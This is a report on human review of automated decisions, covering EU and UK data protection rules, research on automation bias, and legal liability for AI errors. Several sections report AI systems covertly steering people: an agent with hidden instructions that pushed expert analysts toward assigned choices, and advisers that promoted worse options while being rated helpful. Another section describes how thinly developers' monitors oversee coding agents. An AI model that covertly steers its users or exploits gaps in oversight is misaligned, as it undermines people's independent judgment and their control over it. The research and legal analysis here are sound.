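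In Britain, the employer could keep this process if it told the rejected applicants about the automated decision and offered them the required safeguards. In the EU, it would need an exception. In their 2017 guidelines, the data protection authorities accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to produce a shortlist. An employer with 400 would have a much weaker argument, because a recruiter could read that many in a week.

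A system that selects cases for human review causes fewer problems if it sends every possible refusal to a person and approves the rest. This would satisfy a rule that covers only adverse decisions, such as California's health insurance law, if the person really decides. The approvals might still be automated decisions under the GDPR, but the contract exception would often cover them, and few customers would object.

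A third kind of system selects people for investigation. An investigator who examines the evidence and reaches a conclusion has made a human decision, even if software chose the suspect. The selection usually has no significant effect of its own, but the system may also freeze the suspect's money during the investigation. The ICO treats an automatic freeze on a bank account as a decision that can be significant, so the later investigation would not make up for the lack of human involvement in the freeze.

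### A person who signs a batch

At the end of each day, a manager receives a list of 200 proposed refusals with a one-line reason for each. The manager reads the list in ten minutes and approves it with one signature. That leaves three seconds for each person, too little to consider the relevant data. The refusals would count as solely automated under the ICO's draft, and the manager would not have done the analysis that California's definition requires. If a clinician denied medical care in this way, the insurer would also break California's health insurance law, because nobody would have considered each patient's history.

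Signing once at the end would be harmless if the manager had opened all 200 files during the day and formed a view on each. Opening only ten as a sample would be a spot check, and the other 190 refusals would still be solely automated.

In the British tax case of Rogers and Shaw, the tribunal accepted selection criteria that officers had approved in advance, but it was deciding only whether an officer had authorised a notice. Under data protection law, the test is whether a person took a meaningful part in a decision about the individual, and approving the criteria months earlier does not meet it.

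The ICO's draft makes an exception for simple rules. In the ICO's view, a system that only applies a rule set by a person has not made a separate decision. For example, a shop that decides which payment cards to accept has made that decision itself, even though a machine rejects the other cards. The exception could cause trouble because an agency running a scheme like Robodebt might claim it, on the grounds that its officials chose the averaging formula and the computer only applied it.

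That argument should fail. The computer analysed each person's income records and produced a finding that the person owed money, and the ICO says that this kind of evaluation makes an output a decision. A rule about payment cards involves no such finding about the customer. But the draft has no example of a fixed formula that produces a finding about someone, and many of the systems public bodies use work that way.

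### Britain's move from a ban to a right of challenge

Inside Privacy quotes the ICO's description of the British reform as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". The reform changes less for the many firms that already had an exception. A bank that could rely on the contract exception, for example, could already refuse a loan automatically and offer a human review afterwards. The reform matters more to organisations that had no exception. A credit bureau, for instance, usually has no contract with the people it scores. If lenders draw strongly on its scores, a bureau in the EU needs those people's explicit consent or a law that authorises the scoring. In Britain, it can generally go ahead if it provides the safeguards.

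One argument for the British approach is that a ban encourages token review. A firm that may not decide by software alone can hire someone to approve the software's answers and claim that a person decided. The firm then pays for a review that catches no errors, and the affected person may lose the right to contest the decision under Article 22 because the firm no longer treats it as automated. If the law lets software make the decision, the firm has less reason to pretend that a person did, and its reviewers can spend their time on people who have explained why they think the decision is wrong.

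The first argument for a ban is that it protects people who never complain. Appeals resolved about 7% of MiDAS fraud cases. If a system wrongly refused 1,000 people and the same share challenged the result, 930 would be left with a wrong decision even if every challenge succeeded. Those who do not complain may be ill, unable to read the letter or unaware that software was involved. A ban instead puts the burden on the organisation, which knows how its system operates and chose to use it.

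A challenge also comes too late to prevent some kinds of harm. The drivers whom Uber suspended lost their income immediately, and a successful complaint could not undo the days they spent without it. People also need to know the reasons for a decision to contest it effectively. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that an organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. If it wants to withhold them as a trade secret, it must put that claim to a court or regulator. An Austrian court then gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation, according to Rijo. British law also requires organisations to provide information about automated decisions, but a right of challenge will achieve little if that information is vague.

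Britain's approach suits routine decisions, for which a right of appeal is enough, while a ban on automated decisions suits accusations and decisions that cause lasting harm, which should involve a person beforehand. Neither British nor EU law divides decisions this way. Britain's strictest conditions depend on the kind of data used, so a lender that uses an applicant's health records faces tighter limits than a platform that uses location data to accuse a driver of fraud. The EU's ban covers both cases, but a wider contract exception could exempt many such decisions. Canada's directive on automated decisions by federal agencies comes closer, because it requires more human involvement as the likely impact rises. The Platform Work Directive comes closest for the people it covers, because it identifies the decisions that can end someone's income and requires a person to make them.

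## How well people catch the errors of automated systems

Laws that require a person to take part in a decision assume the person will notice when the software is wrong. Researchers test this by giving people machine output that contains known mistakes and measuring how often it misleads them. In some studies, doctors spotted most of the false information a chatbot had made up. In another, inexperienced radiologists got four out of five cases wrong when the software was wrong.

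### How automation bias and vigilance decline work

Automation bias is the habit of accepting a machine's output without enough checking. A doctor with this bias may follow a wrong suggestion that the scan contradicts, or miss a tumour because the software did not mark it.

The bias often builds up gradually. A reviewer sees the system's answer before studying the case, so the answer becomes their starting point. They look for evidence that supports it and stop when they find some. Because the system is usually right, checking takes time but rarely changes anything, so the reviewer learns to check less. They then find fewer of the system's errors, which makes it look more reliable than it is.

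Vigilance decline is the loss of attention during a long watch for something rare. It can affect people who get no advice from a machine, such as a guard watching security cameras. Concentration is tiring, and someone who has just seen several hundred normal cases expects the next one to be normal too. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to find target objects in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

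This makes a very accurate system hard to supervise. At those rates, people checking 10,000 pictures would miss 350 targets if half the pictures contained one, and 30 if 1% did. When errors are rare, fewer get through in total, but the reviewer is more likely to miss each one.

### What earlier research found

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed decades of experiments, many from aviation. They concluded that complacency, meaning poor monitoring of a machine that seems reliable, and automation bias both depend on how people divide their attention. Complacency appears mainly when people are doing several tasks at once. Both experts and beginners are vulnerable, and neither training nor instructions reliably prevent the problem.

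Green's 2022 review examined 41 policies for human oversight of government algorithms. He found little evidence that people could do what these policies expected of them. He proposed requiring agencies to show that their form of oversight works before they use an algorithm, which would put the burden of proof on the agency instead of on the people its decisions affect.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. People working with AI usually did better than people working alone, but on average they did about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone, the person or the AI. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the person was more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. A likely explanation is that someone less accurate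 than a system cannot easily tell which of its answers to change.

A 2024 trial with 50 doctors fits this pattern. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that doctors who could use a language model had a median score of 76% for diagnostic reasoning, against 74% for doctors with only conventional resources. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors with only conventional resources. The doctors who could use the model therefore gained almost nothing from its much better answers because they relied on it too little, which is as much a failure of review as relying on it too much.

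### Doctors who receive wrong advice

In a 2023 experiment described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
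|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The gap between the columns includes any help that the correct suggestions gave, so the wrong ones did less harm than the full gap. The product was also imaginary, and its 30% error rate would probably have made radiologists in a real clinic start to distrust it.

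*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a later randomised trial, held in Pakistan between June and August 2025, that tested whether training protects doctors from AI's errors. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, the doctors diagnosed six cases and could consult, change or ignore ChatGPT's suggestions. One group got suggestions without errors, while the other got suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Average accuracy was 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second. If the whole difference came from the three faulty cases, accuracy on those cases was about 23 percentage points lower. The doctors had learned about AI's weaknesses and had full authority to reject its advice, but the two together did not prevent the drop in accuracy.

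Wrong advice can also be worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, but incorrect advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without help.

*A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a more encouraging trial. General cardiologists reported that 6.5% of the responses from AMIE, a medical language model, contained clinically significant hallucinations, meaning claims the model had made up. Cardiologists overseeing AMIE identified most of the hallucinations, and together they and AMIE made fewer errors overall. They often described the hallucinations as mild, and the 6.5% figure may leave out some they did not notice.

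*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested a chatbot that prepared reports for specialists before real consultations. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of specialists who received the reports from the notes of those who did not. The notes should have differed if specialists had simply copied the chatbot's conclusions, so this is good evidence against wholesale copying. It does not show how many of the chatbot's mistakes the specialists would have caught.

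Studies may disagree partly because they used different kinds of participants. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that found no bias all gave experts tasks from their own field, and studies that found bias under those conditions found much weaker evidence of it. The mammogram experiment is an exception, since its participants were specialists doing familiar work. Expertise and a realistic task therefore reduce the risk, but an organisation can't assume they remove it.

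### Recruiters who follow a biased ranking

Bias in hiring software can pass to the people who use it. *BiasLab* (2026) describes an experiment in which people chose between job candidates with advice from an AI that favoured some racial groups. The participants chose candidates from each group at equal rates when they had no advice, but picked the favoured candidates up to 90% of the time when the AI advised them.

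Such a bias is hard to catch case by case, because each choice may look reasonable. A recruiter who reads two good applications and picks the one the system ranked higher has made no identifiable mistake. The pattern appears only when someone compares hundreds of choices.

### The trial behind the 86% figure

In a trial by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 86% of the time people chose the option their AI agent had been secretly told to favour. Anthropic published the trial in October 2026 in the paper *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, and Pistillo and colleagues cite it in their paper on AI agents at AI developers.

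The participants were 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to establish what caused a result. Each used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative. They had to assess whether an advice programme had made farms more productive, then recommend whether to expand or end it.

The analysis involved four choices with two defensible options each. One choice was whether to measure the crop per hectare or per dollar of operating cost (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each participant and each choice. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, leave the data alone and change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

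Participants agreed with the coin flip 86% of the time, compared with about half the time if the agent had had no influence. In 77% of the decisions, the agent gave its opinion before the participant had taken a position. Participants who already had an opinion switched sides 60% of the time when the agent disagreed.

Both options were defensible, so the 86% does not measure how often experts missed errors. The agent seems to have improved the work in other ways. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports serious flaws in 55% of the analyses done without AI and in 6% of those done with it, and the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. The trial is evidence that experts lost much of their independence, which matters most when the person is there to give a separate judgment.

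The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. Its assigned preference at that step shifted participants' choices by about 17 percentage points, which could have been due to chance. But the four earlier coin flips alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. If an organisation reserves only the last step of a workflow for a person, whatever controls the earlier steps may therefore largely determine the outcome.

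Participants' accounts showed little of this influence. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent at all. The Transmitter reports a similar result from an older experiment, in which a manipulated asking price influenced estate agents' valuations as much as students', but the students admitted it and the estate agents largely did not. A reviewer's written reasons are therefore weak evidence that they reached a conclusion independently, although regulators and courts may have little other evidence.

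The trial was limited to one task with artificial data, and the participants knew the methods but not farming. Real agents do not usually have instructions to take sides, but even without them, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Many teams using the same agent could therefore reach the same conclusion and mistake it for independent agreement.

In a separate experiment, Sabour, Liu and colleagues had AI advisers give 233 people advice on purchases and personal problems (Nonalgorithmic, *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful*, 2026). Some of the advisers had a hidden aim of promoting a worse option. These advisers raised the odds that a person would prefer that option by roughly five to eight times, yet at least three-quarters of the people they advised called them helpful. The participants were members of the public making their own choices, so the result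 is weak evidence about trained reviewers. It suggests that asking users whether a system is helpful is a poor way to find its errors.

### Overrides in working systems

It is easy to count how often reviewers overrule a system, but a low rate does not show whether anyone checked, as with the clerk who confirmed 5,000 refusals.

The EDPS gives the example of the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to predict whether suspects would reoffend. Officers made the final decision but frequently followed the tool. By contrast, research by Stevenson, cited in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), found that judges in Kentucky adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations at first but gradually returned to their old habits.

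Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies of software that warns about unsafe prescriptions and found that doctors dismissed between 49% and 96% of the warnings. Many of the warnings were irrelevant to the patient. Doctors who get used to dismissing warnings will sometimes dismiss one that matters, so a high override rate does not prove that they review the warnings carefully.

A better measure is whether people override the system more often when it is wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) checked this at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Software gave each call a risk score to help staff decide whether to investigate, and a technical fault made some scores wrong. Staff followed the faulty scores less often than the correct ones, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. They did not know about the fault, but they had the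 caller's account and the family's records. This is some of the strongest evidence that human review can work in a public service.

### The lawsuits over insurers' bulk denials

The shortest reported reviews come from US health insurance. ProPublica reported in March 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software called PxDx compared each diagnosis with a list of tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for it, and doctors signed the denials in batches. Cigna answered that the process speeds up payment for common, inexpensive services, and that nobody is refused care because it happens after treatment. Patients may still get an unexpected bill when a request is denied.

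Cigna members sued the insurer in California in July 2023, alleging that its doctors denied claims without opening patients' files. In March 2025, a federal judge let part of the case continue.

A lawsuit filed in Minnesota in November 2023 challenges UnitedHealth's use of nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long an elderly patient will need care after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs allege that the insurer used these estimates to cut off payment for nursing care against doctors' advice, and that employees who departed from them risked discipline or dismissal. UnitedHealth says that the tool does not make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of good faith to go ahead, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

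The Minnesota complaint alleges that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, based on the share of appealed denials that the insurer or a judge reversed, but also that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals, with no information about the other 99,800. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be much lower. Even so, a 90% reversal rate would mean that whatever review took place before those denials failed badly.

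### How much agents' work people see at AI developers

At the companies that build the most advanced AI, the main limit on human review is volume. Pistillo and colleagues estimate from OpenAI's published figures that its monitoring software passes between 0.001% and 0.01% of its coding agents' sessions to a person. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, or one or two in every thousand. AI filters these further, and people read about 50 of them, which is at most about one in a million of all records on the monitored platform.

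Reviewing only a small share is not necessarily a problem, since most agent activity is harmless and the monitors may choose the right 50 for review. But reviewers can correct only what the monitors show them. If a monitor fails to recognize the same kinds of mistakes as the agent it checks, the reviewers won't see those mistakes.

The number of reviewers also limits how quickly they can respond in a crisis. At 50 flags a week, reviewers would need almost two years to read 5,000 flags from an incident, although a company would presumably bring in more staff. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run did not end for another two and a half hours.

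Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of how well these reviewers catch errors. Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not extensively evaluate its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work.

### Testing reviewers with seeded errors

*VITAL* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a safety control that an organisation must test like any other. The most direct test is to place known mistakes, called seeded errors, among real cases and count how many the reviewers catch.

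The US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto the X-rays of real bags and records how often screeners spot them. US clinical laboratories must analyse test samples without being told the correct results, and can face sanctions if they do badly.

An insurer could use the same method. If it added 100 false denials to a month's files and its reviewers caught 70, the estimated detection rate would be 70%, with a 95% margin of error of about nine percentage points. If the reviewers also found 35 real errors that month, the insurer could estimate that there were 35 ÷ 0.7 = 50 real errors and that the reviewers missed 15. The insurer would have to remove every seeded denial before the notices went out, including the 30 its reviewers missed.

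This estimate assumes that real errors are as easy to spot as seeded ones, but they are often harder. People who invent mistakes tend to choose clear ones, such as a denial for the wrong patient, while a real error may be a subtle misreading of a medical history. If reviewers catch only 35% of real errors, the 35 they found came from a total of 100, so 65 got through instead of 15. Testing reviewers with the system's past mistakes is more realistic than inventing new ones.

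Pistillo and colleagues warn that reviewers may also behave differently when they suspect a test. Laboratory staff who recognise a test sample, for example, may take extra care with it. Seeding also makes errors more common, which improves detection. If one real denial in 1,000 is wrong and the insurer seeds enough errors to raise the total to one in 50, its reviewers have more reason to stay alert. The measured detection rate then applies only while the seeding continues. This is a reason to seed permanently, since reviewers would also stay more alert to real errors.

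The insurer also needs to include cases that it knows the system decided correctly, so that it can measure how often reviewers overturn correct decisions. If it used only seeded errors, a reviewer who overturned every denial would catch all 100.

### When review helps

Reviewers do best when they have information that the system lacked. Staff in Allegheny County could compare a score with what a caller had told them. A reviewer who sees only the system's summary can check whether the summary makes sense but not whether it is true. The system's own explanations are a weak substitute for outside information, because explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. The same review reports that people tend to defer more when output is harder to verify.

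Reviewers also need enough time to use that information. Even a skilled reviewer cannot read a medical record at 1.2 seconds per case. Checking can also reduce how much people get done. Iqbal (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, reports on 20 professionals who took a data science test with an AI agent. Those who delegated more work to the agent finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's work, so they completed less. Managers who reward reviewers for the number of cases they close therefore discourage the checking that catches errors.

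People who oversee an automated system need the authority to overrule it in practice, not just formally. The EDPS notes that people may hesitate to overrule a system because they fear the consequences if the system turns out to be right. It also describes the algorithm that England's exam regulator used in 2020, which gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator used the algorithm.

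People tend to miss errors when nearly every warning is false, as with many prescription alerts, because they stop reading the warnings. They also stop expecting errors that are extremely rare, and so overlook them. An organisation can address the first problem by removing useless warnings and the second by deliberately inserting errors for people to find.

Finally, reviewers should form a judgment before they see the machine's. A radiologist could record a rating for a mammogram, then look at the software's suggestion and explain any change. The organisation could then count how often reviewers changed a right answer to a wrong one. Reviewers may still defer to the machine, since analysts in the Anthropic trial often gave up an opinion they already held. Working through the whole case also takes up most of the time that automation was supposed to save, so few organisations could do this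 for every routine claim.

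## How an error made by software becomes the firm's liability

When reviewers miss an error, the person it harms will usually want compensation. Software is not a legal person, so they have to bring the claim against a person or a company, and the firm that used the system is the obvious defendant.

### Why a firm is not vicariously liable for its software

Vicarious liability makes one person pay for a wrong that another committed. If a shop's delivery driver carelessly knocks down a pedestrian, the pedestrian can claim from the shop without showing that the shop itself did anything wrong. The pedestrian only has to show that the driver was an employee, or in a similar position, and committed a wrong closely connected with the job.

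The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded in its July 2026 statement, drafted by six barristers including Lavy and Munden, that a firm is not vicariously liable for software that replaces an employee. Mishcon de Reya summarises the reasoning as being that a party can be vicariously liable only for another legal person who is itself liable. An AI system is not a legal person and cannot be liable, so there is no liability to pass on to the firm.

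An employer can still be liable when an employee misuses the software. Whittaker explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that the analysis is the same as for any other wrong by an employee. If a surveyor copies a program's valuation into a report without looking at the house, the surveyor has been careless and the firm is liable.

The reasoning is legally sound, but it can leave a patient worse off when software makes a mistake than when an employee does. If a pharmacy employee carelessly misreads a prescription for 1.0 mg as 10 mg, the pharmacy is liable. If software makes the same mistake, the patient has to show that someone else was careless, perhaps the manager who bought the program or the team that tested it. As with the hospital's diagnostic tool, the patient may get nothing if all of them took reasonable care, and even a non-delegable duty would probably not help. Claimants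 therefore need other ways to hold the firm liable.

### A statement can be the firm's own

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, he went to Air Canada's website to book a flight. The site's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. According to another page on the site, the fare did not apply to trips already taken, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

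Moffatt brought a claim in British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes. For negligent misrepresentation he had to prove that:

- the airline owed him a duty of care
- the statement was untrue or misleading
- the airline had been careless in making it
- he had reasonably relied on it
- he had lost money as a result

In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information given by its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of it against another. The tribunal awarded him C$650.88, plus interest and fees.

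The decision does not bind other courts. Its finding that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care rested on little more than the chatbot's wrong answer, because the airline had told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked. Jasper Wong, writing in Counsel magazine, thinks *Moffatt* may be the only decision directly on whether a firm owes customers a duty of care over its chatbot's careless statements. He argues that two UK Supreme Court rulings from 2021 support such a duty in English law, although no court has settled the matter.

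A German appeal court rejected the same defence in 2026. A medical practice's website chatbot had allegedly told visitors that the practice's two doctors were specialists in aesthetic medicine or in plastic and aesthetic surgery. They were not, and a consumer organisation sued under unfair competition law. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm held the doctors, who were the company's managing directors, responsible for the chatbot's statements, regardless of its training data. According to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), the court prohibited the claims about the doctors' qualifications but allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice because the question was new.

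DLA Piper reads the two cases as a sign that courts are in effect making companies strictly liable for their chatbots, meaning liable without proof of carelessness. That fits the German case, since a German court can order a business to stop misleading people without finding it at fault. It fits *Moffatt* less well, because an airline that produced records of thorough testing could at least have argued that it had been careful.

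The Taskforce expects English courts to ask how the business presented the chatbot. If it appeared to communicate with the business's authority, its statements are likely to count as the business's own, A&O Shearman reports. A clear notice that the answers are AI-generated and unreviewed makes this less likely. But a line of small print saying that the answer may be wrong hardly changes the fact that a customer who asks about refund policy on an airline's own website is asking the airline.

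False statements can also harm people who never used the chatbot. A search engine's AI summary might, for example, wrongly describe a builder as a convicted fraudster. Under English defamation law, the Taskforce would ask whether the company participated in or authorised the publication. According to Mishcon de Reya, a company is more likely to have done so if a person there reviews the output before it is published, or if the company deliberately uses AI to publish statements to the public as part of its business.

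A company that publishes AI text commercially will probably count as a publisher even if nobody reviews the text. Whittaker points out that several common defences are unavailable for wholly AI-generated statements that no person reviewed, so a company that skips the review could lose its defence and still face the claim.

Deceit is harder to prove, because someone must have intended the false statement or been reckless about its truth, and must also have meant another person to believe it. Nobody at the firm needs to have read the particular message, so a manager who told a sales chatbot to say whatever closes the sale, without caring whether it was true, might well have the necessary state of mind.

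### A contract can bind a firm although no person saw it

A firm can make a contract through software without any employee knowing about it. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual reviewed its terms. The contract still needs the ordinary elements: an offer, an acceptance, something of value given in exchange, and an apparent intention to be bound. Courts normally judge that intention by how it appeared to the other party.

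The issue is harder when one side's software makes a bad bargain. A court may set a contract aside if one party was mistaken about its terms and the other knew of the mistake. If nobody on either side was aware of the contract, the court has to decide whose knowledge counts.

Singapore's highest court considered a software error in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it using software written by Maxime Boonen, one of B2C2's directors. If the software could not find enough market prices, it offered to sell ether at a fixed price of 10 bitcoin each, about 250 times the going rate.

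In April 2017, Quoine failed to update some of its systems after a password change. Its exchange stopped receiving outside prices, and most of the ordinary offers disappeared. The exchange then wrongly calculated that some other customers had too little collateral and automatically bought ether to close their positions. B2C2's fallback offers were still in place, and through them it sold about 309 ether, worth some 12 bitcoin, for roughly 3,092 bitcoin. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades, although its own terms described a filled order as irreversible. B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

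Quoine argued that the trades were void because the buyers had been mistaken. The majority of the court looked at Boonen's knowledge because his program was deterministic. It always produced the same output from the same inputs, so it could do only what he had written. The majority asked whether, at any time from writing the program to the trades, he had known that only a mistaken buyer would accept such an offer and had meant to take advantage of that. They found that he had not. He had set the price to protect B2C2 when market data failed. The majority also thought that any mistake concerned how the exchange would operate, not the terms of the trades. Quoine was therefore liable for reversing the trades.

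Lord Mance, a retired UK Supreme Court judge, dissented. He would have asked whether a reasonable trader who learned of the trades would have realised at once that something had gone fundamentally wrong. Any trader would have realised this, because the trades were made at 250 times the market price.

Lord Mance's approach looks better suited to AI agents. Nobody who builds an agent on a large language model can foresee every offer it might make, so a court that looks for the programmer's knowledge will usually find none. The programmer may also work for a developer that has never heard of the deal. His test does make contracts less certain, because a party that regrets a trade can always try to describe it as an obvious error. A high threshold would limit that problem, for example by covering a price 250 times too high but not one 20% too high.

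The Taskforce's statement does not cover the formation of contracts by AI, so English firms have less guidance here than on negligence. Firms are safest assuming that an AI agent's deals bind them. Suppose a hotel tells its purchasing agent to spend no more than £5,000 on towels, but the agent orders £50,000 worth from a supplier that never saw the limit and had no reason to suspect a mistake. The hotel will probably have to pay. Blocking orders above the limit would protect the hotel much better than only instructing the agent not to place them.

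### A firm can be careless in choosing, testing or supervising a system

A claimant in negligence must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell below the required standard, and caused them a foreseeable kind of loss. Where software made the error, the claimant will often have to examine the conduct of the people responsible for the system as well as its output. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) notes that the negligence may lie in human decisions about how to design, test and deploy the system.

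According to the Taskforce, professionals such as surveyors and doctors are likely to breach their duty if they use a new system, or one from an untested supplier, without checking that it suits the task, or if they put a client's confidential information into a system that does not keep it secure. Professionals who use AI to serve clients should understand it well enough, and may have to tell clients where they used it. Courts will probably consult industry guidance and expert evidence to decide how much testing was enough, and the answer will change as practice does.

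A firm can be at fault for badly supervising the use of a reliable machine, as the English Court of Appeal decided in *The Lady Gwendolen* (1965). The brewer Guinness owned a ship whose captain regularly sailed at full speed through fog, glancing at the radar from time to time. In November 1961 he hit and sank an anchored vessel in the Mersey. Guinness was vicariously liable for the captain in any case, but it wanted to use a legal cap on damages that was open only to owners who were not themselves at fault. The court refused because nobody in the company's management had made sure that the captain used radar properly or examined the ship's records, which would have shown how fast it travelled in fog.

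A firm that never examines how its staff rely on software is in much the same position. The fault lay in letting people trust the radar too much, not in the radar itself, and experiments on automation bias describe the same problem.

Negligence is a weak remedy for automated decisions because many of the people affected have lost only money or an opportunity. English law rarely allows a claim for purely financial loss unless the defendant took on some responsibility towards the claimant. A patient injured by software can sue the hospital, but an applicant wrongly refused a loan by a bank's software will struggle to show that the bank owed a duty of care.

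The other weakness is that causation is hard to prove. The claimant must normally show that, more likely than not, the loss would not have happened "but for" the carelessness. If a hospital skipped a test of its diagnostic tool, and the test would have revealed 60% of faults like the one that hurt the patient, the patient can probably prove causation. If the test would have revealed only 30%, the claim is likely to fail, even though the hospital was still careless.

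The Taskforce lists several ways for courts to ease this problem. A court may draw conclusions against a firm whose failure to keep records created the uncertainty. Experts can rerun a system with different inputs or safeguards to see whether the result changes. Where several parties were careless, it may be enough to show that one of them materially contributed to the harm. Courts already use this last approach for industrial diseases and medical negligence, and the Taskforce sees no reason in principle not to extend it to AI. Logs are therefore worth keeping even if they might reveal a mistake, because missing logs can also count against the firm.

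The affected person's own conduct can reduce the damages. In the Taskforce's example, someone follows an AI-planned driving route despite knowing it has serious hazards that another route would avoid. This argument will seldom help a firm whose system refused someone a benefit or a treatment, because that person had no dangerous choice to make.

### A statute can put the duty on the firm

Under some statutes, liability depends only on whether a business produced a forbidden result or failed to do something required. The claimant or regulator must show that the statute covers the business, that the breach occurred, and that no statutory exception applies. The tool the business used matters only if the statute makes it relevant.

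In November 2026, New Zealand's Commerce Commission applied this reasoning to AI in guidance that creates no new law. Under the Fair Trading Act, a business is responsible if its chatbot promises a refund policy that does not exist, or if an AI tool writes a product claim that the business cannot support. The business is responsible even if it bought the tool from an outside provider, according to News Wire's *Commerce Commission AI guidance for New Zealand businesses* (2026).

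An Australian court had already applied a similar statute to an algorithm. Trivago, a hotel price comparison site, advertised itself as a way to find the best deal. Its ranking algorithm gave heavy weight to how much booking sites paid for each click, and in about two-thirds of listings it put a more expensive offer above a cheaper one. The Federal Court found in 2020 that Trivago had misled consumers, and it later imposed a penalty of A$44.7 million. The case required expert evidence on how the algorithm ranked offers, but no proof that anyone at Trivago had meant to mislead.

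Other statutory duties require a business to maintain proper controls. Knight Capital paid $12 million to settle the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case over its 45 minutes of faulty trading. The rule it broke required brokers with direct market access to have safeguards reasonably designed to stop erroneous orders. The commission did not have to show that any customer lost money.

Britain's regulators are taking the same position on personal AI agents, which act for consumers, for instance by making purchases. On 30 October 2026, the competition, financial, data protection and communications regulators published a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), on their work in this area and how existing legal frameworks apply to such agents. On 16 November, they sent ministers a letter setting out what they expect of firms bringing these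 products to market (DRCF, 2026).

When Meta launched its Muse agent in Britain eight days later, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA, 2026) responded that the same consumer protection rules apply to it as to any other product. A business must give consumers clear information about the agent that does not mislead them, and its terms must be fair. The CMA can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law.

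A statute can close both gaps in negligence law, because it can cover purely financial loss and remove the need to prove carelessness. But the affected person often depends on a regulator to act, and a penalty goes to the state, so the people who overpaid for a hotel room may receive none of it.

### California's bar on blaming the machine

Air Canada's argument would now fail under a California statute, AB 316. The law, in force since January 2026, applies to civil claims over harm allegedly caused by AI. It bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

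The law does not make anyone strictly liable. A claimant still has to prove every element of the claim, such as duty and carelessness in a negligence case. The defendant may still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and other parties' share of the fault.

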